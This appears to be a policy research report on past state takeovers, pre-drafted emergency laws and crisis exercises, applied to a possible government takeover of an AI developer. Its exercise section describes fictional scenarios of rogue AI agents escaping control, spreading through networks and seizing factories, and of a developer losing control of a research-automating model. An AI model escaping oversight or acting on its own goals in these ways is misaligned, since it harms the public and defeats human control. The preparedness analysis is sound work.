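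The state also bought the bank without knowing the quality of its loans. The Treasury did not check the loans itself, and its financial advisers' contract excluded checking the information they received. It approved the new managers' business plan after less than six weeks. The plan assumed that house prices would fall 5% in 2008, but they fell 13.5%. Until May, the bank used an accounting practice that made its arrears look lower than other lenders'.

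A government takeover of an AI developer could easily go the same way. Officials would inherit the developer's safety tests and forecasts, and would have to rely on them at first. A government that wanted independent figures would need to start collecting them before it took control.

The Treasury responded faster when another lender, Bradford & Bingley, got into trouble in September 2008. It already had the Act, which the National Audit Office judged crucial to the quick response. The Act was not the only reason for the speed, because officials had already been watching the company and had just spent months thinking about the options.

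### What the order to General Motors added

Hospitals received the first General Motors ventilators nine days after the government signed a contract with the company on 8 April 2020. Because no carmaker can learn to build ventilators in nine days, GM must have started before the contract, so the quick delivery does not show that compulsion works that fast.

Just Auto's *GM Kokomo plant will ship first 600 ventilators by end of April* reports that GM held its first calls with Ventec, a small ventilator maker, on 17 and 18 March. GM turned to its suppliers on 20 March and within 72 hours had a plan for obtaining every part. Crews began preparing a plant in Kokomo, Indiana, on 25 March. President Trump issued his order on 27 March, complaining in *Statement on Signing a Memorandum on an Order* that "GM was wasting time" (Trump, 2020).

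People close to the work disagreed. Ventec's chief executive, Chris Kiple, said the order had drawn attention to the shortage but his company could not go any faster (Associated Press, *Trump uses wartime act but GM says it's already moving fast*, 2020). Kaitlin Wowak, a supply chain researcher at the University of Notre Dame, said much the same about GM (Fortune, 2020).

If there was a delay, the government probably caused it. Federal officials had been hesitating over a price of about $1 billion for as many as 80,000 ventilators. Michigan Public's *FEMA Hadn't Ordered Ventilators. Manufacturers Forged Ahead Anyway* (2020) found that other manufacturers had also expanded without waiting for federal orders. One of them, Zoll Medical, was already increasing production 25-fold when the Pentagon activated a standby contract on 26 March, so the order changed who would receive the ventilators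 without adding to the number made.

GM and Ventec first spoke the day before Trump signed his first order under the Defense Production Act. The expectation of compulsion may still explain some of the companies' later effort, because Trump had been talking about the Act for days and no executive wanted to look unpatriotic.

The order did help in getting parts. Dan Purvis, whose company Velentium built the machines that tested the ventilators, told Supply Chain Dive that his team could use it to redirect shipments, flights and trucks. "We never waited in any line," he said. Purvis was describing his own company's success, but the claim is plausible, because a priority rating is meant to put one purchase ahead of others. There is little sign that the order also made GM itself work harder.

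Even at this speed, most of the ventilators came late. GM had expected to make 10,000 a month from mid-April, but the contract required only 6,132 by 1 June and the other 23,868 by the end of August, according to CollisionWeek's *U.S. Announces Contract with General Motors for 30,000 Ventilators* (2020). By the time GM met that deadline, the government needed fewer ventilators. The US Government Accountability Office's audit *Defense Production Act* (2020) records that the health department cut two of its nine priority-rated ventilator contracts because demand had dropped. The auditors also found that agencies did not report their rated orders in one place, which made it hard to judge how much the Act had helped.

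### Operation Warp Speed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020 and put the health and defence departments jointly in charge. It bought doses in advance and paid companies to start large-scale manufacturing before their trials had finished, so taxpayers would bear the loss if a vaccine failed. It did not order anyone to invent a vaccine. Americans received the first doses on 14 December. By the end of the year the two departments had committed about $13 billion.

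Here too, companies had a head start. Research began in January and the first clinical trial in March, two months before the programme existed. Pfizer took no US government money to develop its vaccine, although its partner BioNTech had German funding, and regulators authorized it a week before Moderna's, which the US government had supported heavily. That is only one comparison, but it suggests that federal money mattered less for inventing the vaccines than for having doses ready to ship.

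The government again used its compulsory powers on the supply chain. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), staff at one vaccine plant reported waiting four to 12 weeks for items that typically shipped within a week before the pandemic. By December officials had put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts, which moved those orders ahead of other customers'. Horizon Therapeutics ran short of a medicine for thyroid eye disease because rated vaccine orders had taken its production slots at a contract manufacturer.

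The programme still missed its target of 300 million doses, the first of which were to be available by January 2021. By 31 January, companies had released 63.7 million. One obstacle was hiring people with the specialized skills that vaccine plants need. Officials asked the Defense Department to lend 16 quality-control staff to two plants, and they helped foreign engineers get visas.

### Who stayed, and how control ended

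| Case | Managers | Staff | How control ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Federal managers replaced company presidents in May 1918, often from the same companies | More than two million stayed, with pay rises | Congress returned the lines on 1 March 1920 with six months' guaranteed income |
| Manhattan Project | An Army general over civilian scientists | Universities and contractors employed most of them | A civilian commission took over in January 1947 |
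| Northern Rock | New chairman and board within days | Fell from about 6,000 to 4,479 by the end of 2008 | Virgin Money bought one part at the end of 2011 and the state kept the rest |
| GM ventilators | Stayed | More than 1,000 worked at the plant | GM finished the order in August 2020 and handed the operation to Ventec |
| Operation Warp Speed | Stayed | Stayed with their companies | Its successor dissolved and passed its work to the health department |

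The state replaced senior managers where it wanted to run an existing business differently, and kept them where it needed them to make something new. It also tended to keep control for longer than the emergency lasted. The state returned the railways to their owners 16 months after the armistice. Northern Rock's government guarantees were expected to end in 2011 under its business plan, but part of the bank stayed in public ownership well beyond that. The National Audit Office's *The creation and sale of Northern Rock plc* projected that taxpayers would lose £480 million of the £1.4 billion they had put into the part that Virgin bought. Nuclear weapons never went to private owners, and a government that took over a developer of superintelligence might likewise never consider it safe to give the company back.

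### How far the cases resemble AI

An AI developer depends on a small number of researchers who can resign, as did the Manhattan Project, the vaccine companies and, to a lesser extent, Ventec. In each case the government let the specialists keep a civilian employer. The Army had planned to put the Los Alamos scientists in uniform, but several objected and the University of California employed them instead. Very few left, and only one, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have quit on grounds of conscience. But those scientists thought they were racing Hitler to build the bomb. AI researchers who considered a takeover unnecessary or dangerous would have less reason to stay, and they know they have leverage. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

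Model weights, like bomb designs and vaccine research, can be copied and stolen. Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed the plans of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested its own plutonium bomb in 1949. Soviet engineers still had to build reactors first, while someone who stole model weights would need only computers. In July 2020 Britain, the United States and Canada accused Russian hackers of trying to steal vaccine research. A railway can't be copied, so the 1917 railway takeover is no guide to the security risks of bringing new managers and officials into an AI company.

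Private companies already lead in AI, as they did in their own fields in every case except the Manhattan Project. That favours the method used in 2020, when the government left the experts in charge, guaranteed to buy what they made and removed obstacles. But all five governments wanted more of something, and most of the owners expected payment. The cases therefore provide very little evidence of how a developer would behave if the government wanted it to slow down.

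The product may also change while the state is taking control of it. Los Alamos abandoned its first plutonium bomb design in July 1944 when the metal turned out to be unsuitable for it. Ventec simplified its ventilator because it could not get some parts, and Northern Rock's loans lost value as house prices fell. AI changes faster than any of these. The government nationalized Northern Rock 161 days after the run on the bank began. Kinniment and colleagues reported that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 110 days. At that rate, AI could complete tasks 2.8 times as long after 161 days if training continued.

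Warp Speed is the closest match to AI of the five cases, since its staff were scarce, its research could be copied and private companies led the work. The government also took less control in Warp Speed than in the other four. None of the five is an example of a state seizing an unwilling team of specialists and getting good work from it soon afterwards.

### What famous cases leave out

People remember the Manhattan Project and Warp Speed because they succeeded. In July 1917 Congress voted $640 million for a crash programme to build more than 20,000 military aircraft, but only a few hundred American-made planes had reached the front by the armistice. The government took over the telephone and telegraph companies in August 1918 and returned them a year later, after rate increases and a strike. Germany and Japan also had wartime atomic programmes, but neither built a bomb. Even Warp Speed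 had a lesser-known failure, when a Baltimore factory it had paid for contaminated millions of vaccine doses.

Adding such cases would lengthen the typical time from control to useful output, and some never produced any. It would probably change the time from decision to legal control much less, because a signature takes about as long whether the programme succeeds or fails. Some takeovers would still not count as successes because they failed on legal grounds, as Truman's steel seizure did.

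The five cases also leave out takeovers that governments threatened but never carried out. This gap is harder to fill because such episodes leave few orders or audits to study. Governments sometimes get what they want by threat alone, and if this happens often, the five cases make formal control look more necessary than it is. They could also make governments look more decisive than they are, if companies often refuse and the government then backs down.

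## Laws and orders drafted before past crises

Britain had no law ready for nationalizing Northern Rock and was slow to do it, which suggests that governments should write their emergency laws in advance. In the four cases below, officials had incomplete drafts when the crisis came, and the legislature passed a law within weeks. But in three of the four, officials relied heavily on a measure they had not planned to use or had not yet written.

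| Law | What existed beforehand | Time from formal proposal to signature | What officials or legislators changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Banking Act, 1933 | Two of its five titles | Less than a day | Added emergency currency and wide powers over banks and gold |
| USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | Years of requests for surveillance powers | 37 days | Added expiry dates and limits on detaining immigrants |
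| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, 2008 | A ten-page memo | 13 days | Added oversight and unrelated tax breaks |
| Coronavirus Act, 2020 | A draft influenza bill | 6 days | Added a vote every six months |

### The banking bill of March 1933

When Franklin Roosevelt became president on 4 March 1933, every state had closed its banks or limited withdrawals. He closed all banks from 6 March, and Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act three days later. According to HeinOnline's *A New Deal on Banking Reform* (2023), the House approved it at four in the afternoon after an hour's debate, the Senate followed by 7:30, and Roosevelt signed it that evening. He was still correcting the text until noon, so there was no time to print copies for members.

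In *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933*, Awalt (1969) recalls taking Title II of the Emergency Banking Act whole from a draft he kept locked in his office. He was acting Comptroller of the Currency, the official who supervises national banks, and the draft dealt with a problem he already had: a few creditors or shareholders could block the reorganization of a failed bank. Federal Reserve History's *Emergency Banking Act of 1933* credits the law to Treasury staff working under the outgoing president, Herbert Hoover, which seems only partly right given Awalt's account.

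Title III let banks sell preferred stock. A banker had suggested this to Hoover a year earlier, and Awalt had put a draft bill in his safe after the government's lending agency showed little interest. In March officials added a provision letting that agency buy the stock. They worked out most of the rest between 4 and 8 March, with Hoover's Treasury secretary, Ogden Mills, staying on to help.

The most important new part was Title IV, which let the Federal Reserve issue emergency currency against almost any sound bank asset. *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber 2009) traces it to a 1908 law that had helped stop a panic in 1914, so even the improvised part drew on an earlier law. Silber argues that Titles III and IV together convinced depositors that the government stood behind every bank it reopened. By the end of March, the public had returned two thirds of the cash it had withdrawn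 since early February. Roosevelt's later inflationary policies, to which some economists give more credit, cannot explain why people brought so much cash back in March.

The drafts saved time, but a president still had to agree to sign them. On the night of 2 March 1933, officials were preparing a proclamation to close the banks. Hoover's attorney general thought its legal basis, a wartime trading law of 1917, was very weak. Hoover would sign only if Roosevelt agreed and promised to call Congress, and Roosevelt refused to take any responsibility before his inauguration. The next day the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lost over $200 million in gold and $150 million in currency. Roosevelt later signed much the same text. The response to an AI crisis could stall in the same way if the crisis came between an election and an inauguration, though that gap is now 11 weeks instead of four months.

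### An influenza bill for a coronavirus

In October 2016 about 950 British officials and health workers took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a severe influenza pandemic. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, one lesson was that the government would need new laws quickly, and officials began drafting a bill. The Inquiry later published a draft of 21 January 2020, the *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill*, which begins with the emergency registration of nurses and other health professionals.

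COBR, the government's crisis committee, decided on 5 February to plan for an emergency bill. A government paper, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), advised that the legal needs of the new disease were "not fundamentally distinct" from those of influenza. Ministers introduced the Coronavirus Bill on 19 March, and it became law on 25 March. Its passage through Parliament took three sitting days according to the Inquiry, and four according to the Institute for Government's *Coronavirus Act 2020*.

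Swinson (2023), the senior health official responsible for the Act, told the Inquiry that the earlier work on the draft was part of the reason there was time for an ordinary bill. The Act let retired nurses return to work, simplified the registration of deaths and allowed sick pay from the first day of illness. The version sent to the health secretary on 15 March promised Parliament a debate after a year, but the final Act required the Commons to vote every six months on keeping the main powers.

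However, the Act was designed for a disease that would fill hospitals and keep staff at home, and it had no dedicated lockdown power. Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced the first lockdown on 23 March, while the Commons was debating the bill. Ministers imposed the lockdown through regulations under a 1984 public health law, and made most of the later rules the same way. By March 2022 they had laid 582 sets of COVID-19 regulations before Parliament, 118 of which took effect before members had voted on them. Parliament therefore debated the drafted measures in advance but had much less say over the lockdowns.

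Having time to pass a bill was also one reason the government did not use the Civil Contingencies Act, Britain's general emergency law. Government guidance required ministers to use a bill if they could get one through Parliament fast enough, and officials doubted that the situation met the Act's urgency test. They also feared how it would look, and a briefing for Johnson warned that using such extreme powers for the first time would "undoubtedly signal lack of grip". Moosavian and two co-authors think that passing over the Act was a bad mistake, because it was the law best designed for the purpose and the one ministers used least. The Inquiry takes no position on whether ministers should have used it.

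The Bingham Centre's *Report of the Independent Commission on UK Public Health Emergency Powers* (2025), which compared ten foreign systems, concluded that framework legislation passed by Parliament should be the main legal basis for handling health emergencies. Legislators could then debate the powers before an emergency.

Parliament passed the law 49 days after COBR's first decision and spent only six of those days on it. In February, officials had assumed that they would not need the powers before the end of March. The Inquiry concludes that they underestimated how early the government would have to intervene. Their forecast of when they would need the law affected the timing more than the drafting did.

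### Old requests in the USA PATRIOT Act

Eight days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Attorney General John Ashcroft sent Congress a draft law and asked members to pass it within days. His staff could write it so fast because the Justice Department had wanted many of the powers for years. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the Clinton administration had asked for broader wiretapping, including taps that follow a suspect from one phone to another. Congress left much of that out of its 1996 terrorism law. In 2000 the administration had proposed extending the rules for tracing telephone calls to cover the internet.

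Congress limited some of the powers in the draft. Ashcroft had wanted to detain immigrants indefinitely once he certified them as a threat, but Congress required him to bring charges or start deportation within seven days. It also set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. But on 12 October House leaders replaced the Judiciary Committee's unanimously approved bill with one closer to what the administration wanted, and members voted on it the same day. President George W. Bush signed the final law on 26 October.

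The powers in the USA PATRIOT Act were only loosely related to the September 11 attacks. The commission that investigated the attacks found that agencies had failed to share and act on information they already had. Some sections of the Act made it easier for intelligence officers and criminal investigators to share information, but others mostly helped with ordinary crime. Section 213 let agents search a home and tell the owner later. In the 2013 fiscal year, federal courts recorded 11,129 requests for such searches or for extensions of the delay, of which 51 concerned terrorism.

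### The Treasury's "Break the Glass" memo

In April 2008, a month after the government helped rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns, two US Treasury officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote a ten-page memo called "Break the Glass". It set out what to do if the whole banking system came close to failing. Their main proposal was for the Treasury to buy $500 billion of mortgage-related assets from banks at auction. They also described three alternatives, including buying shares in the banks.

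The memo was a policy plan, so Treasury staff still had to write a bill when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed that September. On 20 September they sent Congress a draft of about three pages, which asked for $700 billion with few conditions and would have barred any court from reviewing the Treasury secretary's decisions. Members of both parties objected, and on 29 September the House rejected a longer, negotiated version by 228 votes to 205. The Dow Jones share index fell 7% that day. The Senate passed a new version on 1 October, and the House approved it on 3 October. Bush signed it within hours.

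Congress restored court review, split the money into instalments and created oversight bodies to track it. The Treasury probably lost time by asking for unchecked power. Officials had thought about the economics for months, but much less about which safeguards legislators would insist on.

On 14 October the Treasury changed its plan and announced that it would spend up to $250 billion on shares in banks. It did so because auctions would have taken weeks to organize, and new capital would strengthen a bank more than the same money spent on its doubtful assets. The law allowed the change because its definition of "troubled assets" included any financial instrument that the Treasury secretary, after consulting the chairman of the Federal Reserve, thought it necessary to buy. The April memo also helped, because in it officials had already considered buying shares.

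That broad definition also let the administration lend the bank money to General Motors and Chrysler in December, after a separate rescue bill for carmakers had failed in the Senate. Broad wording lets officials change a plan that proves mistaken, but it also lets them use the law for purposes that legislators have just declined to support.

### Plans that officials left unused

The US National Security Council wrote a 69-page pandemic playbook in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. It listed questions to settle at each stage of an outbreak, such as whether health workers had enough protective equipment, and identified the departments responsible. It included new coronaviruses among the possible threats. When Politico published the playbook in March 2020, officials in the Trump administration replied that they had newer and better plans.

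The playbook fitted the crisis better than Britain's influenza bill did, yet it seems to have had much less influence. The officials who wrote it had left government when a new president took office, and their successors were not required to use it. It was also only a guide to making decisions, so someone still had to notice a shortage of masks, find the money and place an order.

In 2019 the US health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, which ended with a four-day simulation in August. In the scenario, a new influenza virus arrived from China, made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. Participants were unsure which department was in charge, and states did not know how to ask for equipment. The organizers also found that the health department's legal powers to lead a response were insufficient and sometimes in conflict. They circulated a draft report in October,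 two months before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cases of COVID-19, which left little time to fix these problems.

Britain had more than three years to act on Exercise Cygnus, which had found its preparations insufficient for a severe pandemic, but apart from the bill it had limited success. The Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concludes that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic" and did not learn enough from its exercises. The government virtually abandoned its 2011 influenza strategy when it first faced COVID-19, and it had no testing and tracing system that it could expand quickly.

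A small team can write a bill at little cost, while a testing system needs laboratories, staff and money every year, even when nothing happens. That may be why Cygnus led to a draft law sooner than it led to the capacity to respond.

### Presidential Emergency Action Documents

American presidents also have secret drafts that need no vote. Presidential Emergency Action Documents are executive orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that officials write in advance for a president to sign in an extreme emergency. The practice dates from the Eisenhower administration, which expected that a nuclear attack might leave no time for drafting and no Congress to consult. In 1958 Eisenhower also secretly chose a group of people, most of them private citizens, to run emergency agencies for matters such as transport, communications and censorship.

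No complete presidential emergency action document in current use has become public, and no president is known to have signed one. Outsiders know about them from related records, many collected by the Brennan Center. Documents from the 1950s to the 1970s would have authorized martial law, censorship, the suspension of habeas corpus (a prisoner's right to challenge detention in court) and the detention of people on an FBI list of supposed subversives. A Justice Department budget request from around 2017 mentioned 56 documents under review.

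In 2022 the center published about 500 pages from the George W. Bush presidential library, while archivists withheld thousands more. The published pages show that officials revised the documents after the attacks of 2001. At least one document appears to rely on section 706 of the Communications Act, which covers closing or taking over communications facilities, and others seem to concern restrictions on Americans' travel. These records are incomplete and do not establish what the current documents would allow.

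Defenders can argue that lawyers draft better orders in calm times than during a crisis, and that enemies should not be able to read the plans. Critics answer that secrecy removes the main benefit of drafting early, because nobody outside the executive branch can object to a bad order before a president signs it. No public evidence shows that Congress has ever overseen the documents, and bills that would require presidents to disclose them to Congress have not passed. Critics also worry that a president could use an order written for nuclear war in a much smaller crisis.

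A prepared order cannot add to the president's lawful powers. If the government issued a secretly prepared order to halt AI training, a developer could challenge it on the same grounds as an order written that day. Preparing the order in advance would mainly save hours of drafting, which matter less if officials have already spent months disagreeing about the danger.

### What made a draft usable

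Officials used drafts when someone who knew the text was still involved. Awalt and Mills had worked on the banking problem for months, and Roosevelt's team let them keep working. Kashkari helped write the Treasury's request to Congress and then ran the programme. By contrast, the pandemic playbook passed to people who had not written it and did not feel bound by it. A new administration might treat its predecessor's AI plans the same way unless career officials maintained them.

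It also helped to have text that somebody could adopt. Awalt had a whole title of a bill to hand over, while the Crimson Contagion team had only a list of problems. The 2008 memo was more than a list of problems but lacked legal text, so the first legal draft was bad.

How closely a draft matched the crisis mattered less than one might expect. The influenza bill was written for a different disease but was still useful, because any serious epidemic leaves hospitals short of staff. The 2008 memo was written for the right crisis, but the Treasury soon dropped the remedy it recommended. In both cases officials could use the parts that did not depend on the scenario, and had to find another legal basis or a loosely worded clause for the rest. This favours drafting AI measures that would be needed in many scenarios, such as access to developers' test results, over a single law for one kind of disaster.

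None of the drafts settled when to act. Hoover waited for Roosevelt, and British ministers waited for a peak they expected later in the spring. A plan that named who would decide, and on what evidence, might have shortened those delays, but none of these cases tests that.

These cases also make drafting in advance look more useful than it is, because historians write about the drafts that were used, and most of the unused ones are probably unknown. The emergency action documents are the largest known American collection of crisis drafts, and none is known to have been used in seven decades of work on them.

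### Whether drafts carry unrelated wishes into law

Civil liberties groups often object that officials keep lists of powers they want and propose them when legislators are too frightened to refuse. The PATRIOT Act is the strongest evidence for this, since agents later used its delayed-notice searches overwhelmingly to investigate ordinary crime.

Britain's influenza bill gives the objection weaker support. The early government paper called its own list of provisions "a maximalist position" and told departments to justify each request and to use existing powers where they could. Some powers that turned out to be unnecessary still became law. Ministers never used the Act's power over gatherings, and they never brought its changes to mental health law into force in England. But most of the unused powers were for problems that a worse epidemic could well have caused, so they look more like precautions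 than long-held wishes.

The Treasury's short draft of the 2008 bank rescue contained no unrelated items, but to win votes the Senate combined the rescue with tax breaks for racetracks, rum producers and makers of children's wooden arrows. Waiting until a crisis to write a law therefore does not keep such items out, because legislators attach them to bills that have to pass. Legislators have a better chance of spotting unrelated items if they can examine a draft in a calm year.

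The 1933 law shows a different danger, that emergency powers can outlast the crisis. Title I extended the president's wartime authority under the 1917 trading law to any declared emergency. A Senate committee found in 1973 that Roosevelt's banking emergency was still legally in force, 40 years after the banks reopened.

Expiry dates are the usual remedy, with mixed results. Ministers ended 20 of the Coronavirus Act's temporary powers early, according to Swinson, and extended four by six months so that Parliament could make them permanent. Some provisions, including those on indemnity for health workers, never had an expiry date. In the United States, Congress made 14 of the PATRIOT Act's 16 expiring provisions permanent in 2006. One likely reason for the difference is that people could see the pandemic receding, whereas no official wanted to declare the terrorist threat over. An AI emergency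 would probably be as hard to declare over as the terrorist threat, since people could still build dangerous models after the first crisis had passed.

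## What crisis exercises about advanced AI have shown

In a tabletop exercise, people who know the field or might have to handle a real crisis work through a fictional one. A facilitator describes the situation, and the players take assigned roles, such as defence secretary, and argue about what to do. The facilitator then moves the story forward and gives them new facts. Notetakers record what the players asked for, what they decided and where they got stuck.

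Crisis exercises are good at finding gaps in authority and information. If players acting as a cabinet want to switch off a group of machines and nobody can say who owns them, a real cabinet probably couldn't find out quickly either. But the exercises give poor estimates of how likely anything is. If half of all possible groups would choose a certain option, four groups picked at random would all choose it one time in 16, so unanimity across four runs proves little. The runs also aren't independent, because the players face much the same script.

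In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that games suit problems where nobody yet knows which factors matter. They also expect American policy on advanced AI to develop mostly through crises, which makes it worth rehearsing some of them.

### The main series

Academics have been developing the game Intelligence Rising since 2019. Teams act as governments and AI companies over several simulated years, and dice settle some of the results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who facilitated 43 games over four years. It reports that races between developers were destabilizing, and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Governments tended to be slow and reactive. In "a large minority of games" they nationalized AI companies or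 formed partnerships with them.

That last finding is the closest to a count of takeovers in any of these series, but it combines takeovers with partnerships, which could be little more than contracts. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) presents the games as support for the fear that competition will lead companies to adopt unsafe technology, but they are weak evidence because a game about rival development programmes encourages players to race.

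The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew on roughly 25 tabletop exercises when it wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within a few years. In the group's games, some players act for the AI systems themselves, which may have aims of their own. In one of the scenario's two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of the leading developer's American rivals and transfer most of their computing power to the leader. The group found this step plausible after running the games, but that judgment doesn't show how often players took it. Some of the group's games start from something like Greenblatt's Plan A, with an alarmed and unusually competent US government leading an international pause. Because those games assume the pause, they can't show whether a government would choose one.

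RAND, an American policy research institute, runs the "Day After AGI" exercises. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In each two-hour exercise, 10 to 16 players face a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. Girven, one of the researchers behind the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds.

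The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran two narrower exercises in 2024. In the June exercise, according to CISA, officials and companies worked through a security incident involving an AI-enabled system. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that the exercise helped CISA work out whom to call at the companies, and the companies work out whom to call in government. CISA used the lessons in a playbook, published in January 2025, for sharing information about AI security incidents, which companies do voluntarily.

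### One crisis, move by move

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario provides the best record of what players wanted to do and what stopped them. RAND ran it four times, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants playing the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts at RAND and elsewhere. The third group's 12 members included one official and nine junior analysts.

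At the start of the exercise, players knew that a cyberattack had hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries had reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible.

Players spent much of the time trying to work out who was behind the attack, because their response depended on the answer. They thought a Chinese attack would be an act of war and call for a forceful response, including moves to pre-empt China around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system was acting alone, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They could not prepare to fight China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, so they looked for steps that made sense in every case, such as strengthening the defences of critical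 infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

Players most wanted the power to shut machines down, but every group doubted that the government could do it on a large scale. They did not know which machines were vulnerable or which could safely go offline, and they would have needed help from the companies, some of them foreign, that made and ran the machines. They had no list of what to unplug, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which is much too broad to identify a particular pumping station. They were also unsure how much economic damage a shutdown would do.

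A week later, players learned that AI agents under nobody's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through networks worldwide and had started taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

All four groups of players wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. All four also wanted to cooperate with China and wished a private channel for this already existed. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and their members disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves. Only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications needed for the rest of the response.

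The measures that Smith and colleagues record include neither nationalization nor a general pause in AI development. This is partly because the agents in the script were already loose, so seizing a developer or stopping a training run would have come too late. Some players in every group wanted a plan to keep AI research going during the attack, because they expected to need AI for defence.

The players also listed almost no legal needs. RAND's researchers were looking for judgments, capabilities and playbooks, and the players worried much more about whether an off switch existed than about whether the president could lawfully order someone to use it. Real officials would have had to answer both questions, and uncertainty about the attacker would have made the legal question harder too. A Chinese attack would meet IEEPA's foreign-threat requirement and the wartime condition for closing wire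 communications, but a runaway American model might meet neither.

### When a developer says it has AGI

RAND's Two Moonshots scenario is closer to the threshold of transformative AI. RAND ran it six times, according to *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Players first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a performance threshold which it said represented AGI, and asked for direct government support.

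Players had to judge whether the company's claim was true without a quick way to check. They also disagreed about what it would mean if true. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage favoured aggressive action that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Players more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Their choices depended heavily on how they defined AGI, because the definition affected how much time they thought they had.

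This is some of the best evidence on how a cabinet might behave at the threshold, and it suggests that better information would not be enough to produce agreement. The scenario makes dealing with the company easier than it might be in reality, because the company wants government help and players discuss investment, energy rules and access to classified data. They would have a harder time with a company that was about to take the government to court.

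### Exercises with governments since 2025

Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls its findings preliminary but recommends that governments start work immediately on the most challenging scenarios.

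RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, later ran exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes how 15 to 20 officials at a time acted as a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The state had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. The officials had not agreed beforehand when such attacks would become a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the model's risks.

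The state's support for the developer made things worse, because acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. A government that had nationalized a developer would have the same conflict of interest, and probably a stronger one. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. The officials then lost their leverage over the first developer.

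American exercises in 2026 were mostly about cyber defence. On 27 April, the Army brought together executives from 14 technology companies and staff from US Cyber Command. Breaking Defense describes a 2027 scenario in which an enemy's AI adapted its attacks on military networks, arguably too fast for human defenders to keep up. The main aim was to identify existing tools the Army could use, according to its *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. The Army's principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, also asked whether people should be less closely involved in defensive AI's decisions during a conflict. An emergency could therefore lead a government to loosen its control over some AI systems while trying to tighten control over others.

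In July, members of the House of Representatives faced simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*. Both American exercises trained people to respond to an enemy that uses AI, but gave them little practice in deciding whether to halt or take over an American developer.

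Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), citing Axios, reports that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have also been practising for a backlash from the public and Washington after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. If officials do not rehearse the same confrontation, the companies could be better prepared than the government for a real one.

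### Whether the US government would notice in time

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, had no players. They wrote three scenarios and worked out what the federal government would know, and what it could do, at each stage:

- A developer uses a new model to automate much of its research and loses control of it.
- A foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model with an insider's help, while the developer is pausing to improve its safeguards.
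- A company publishes a model's weights, and within months people find a cheap way around its safeguards against making biological weapons.

The exercises showed weaknesses at each step between a warning and a decision. Under the reporting rules of the time, a developer that noticed an alarming ability outside a formal safety test did not have to tell anyone. A junior official who heard about it might not know whom to alert. A senior official might not see why a model that was good at AI research was a security threat. If the model's weights had already been stolen or published, the government would have few options.

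The study proposes that officials who detect runaway AI research halt the model's development, secure its weights and assemble experts within 48 hours. It then suggests that the United States "would likely nationalize AI development" and explore an agreement with China. This prediction is the researchers' speculation, so it adds little evidence about what officials would choose.

The loss-of-control scenario starts with models that have already made a company's AI research two to three times faster. METR estimated that capabilities inside Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate. Capability progress is a slightly different measure from research speed, but the estimate suggests that the industry is now close to the scenario's starting point.

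The government has not fully closed any of the main gaps. The cybersecurity agency's playbook makes it clearer whom to call, but contacts go out of date, and the agency lost about a third of its staff in 2025. The exercises since 2024 partly meet the study's recommendation for regular drills, but they have focused on cyberattacks. California's SB 53 also protects some employees who report catastrophic risks.

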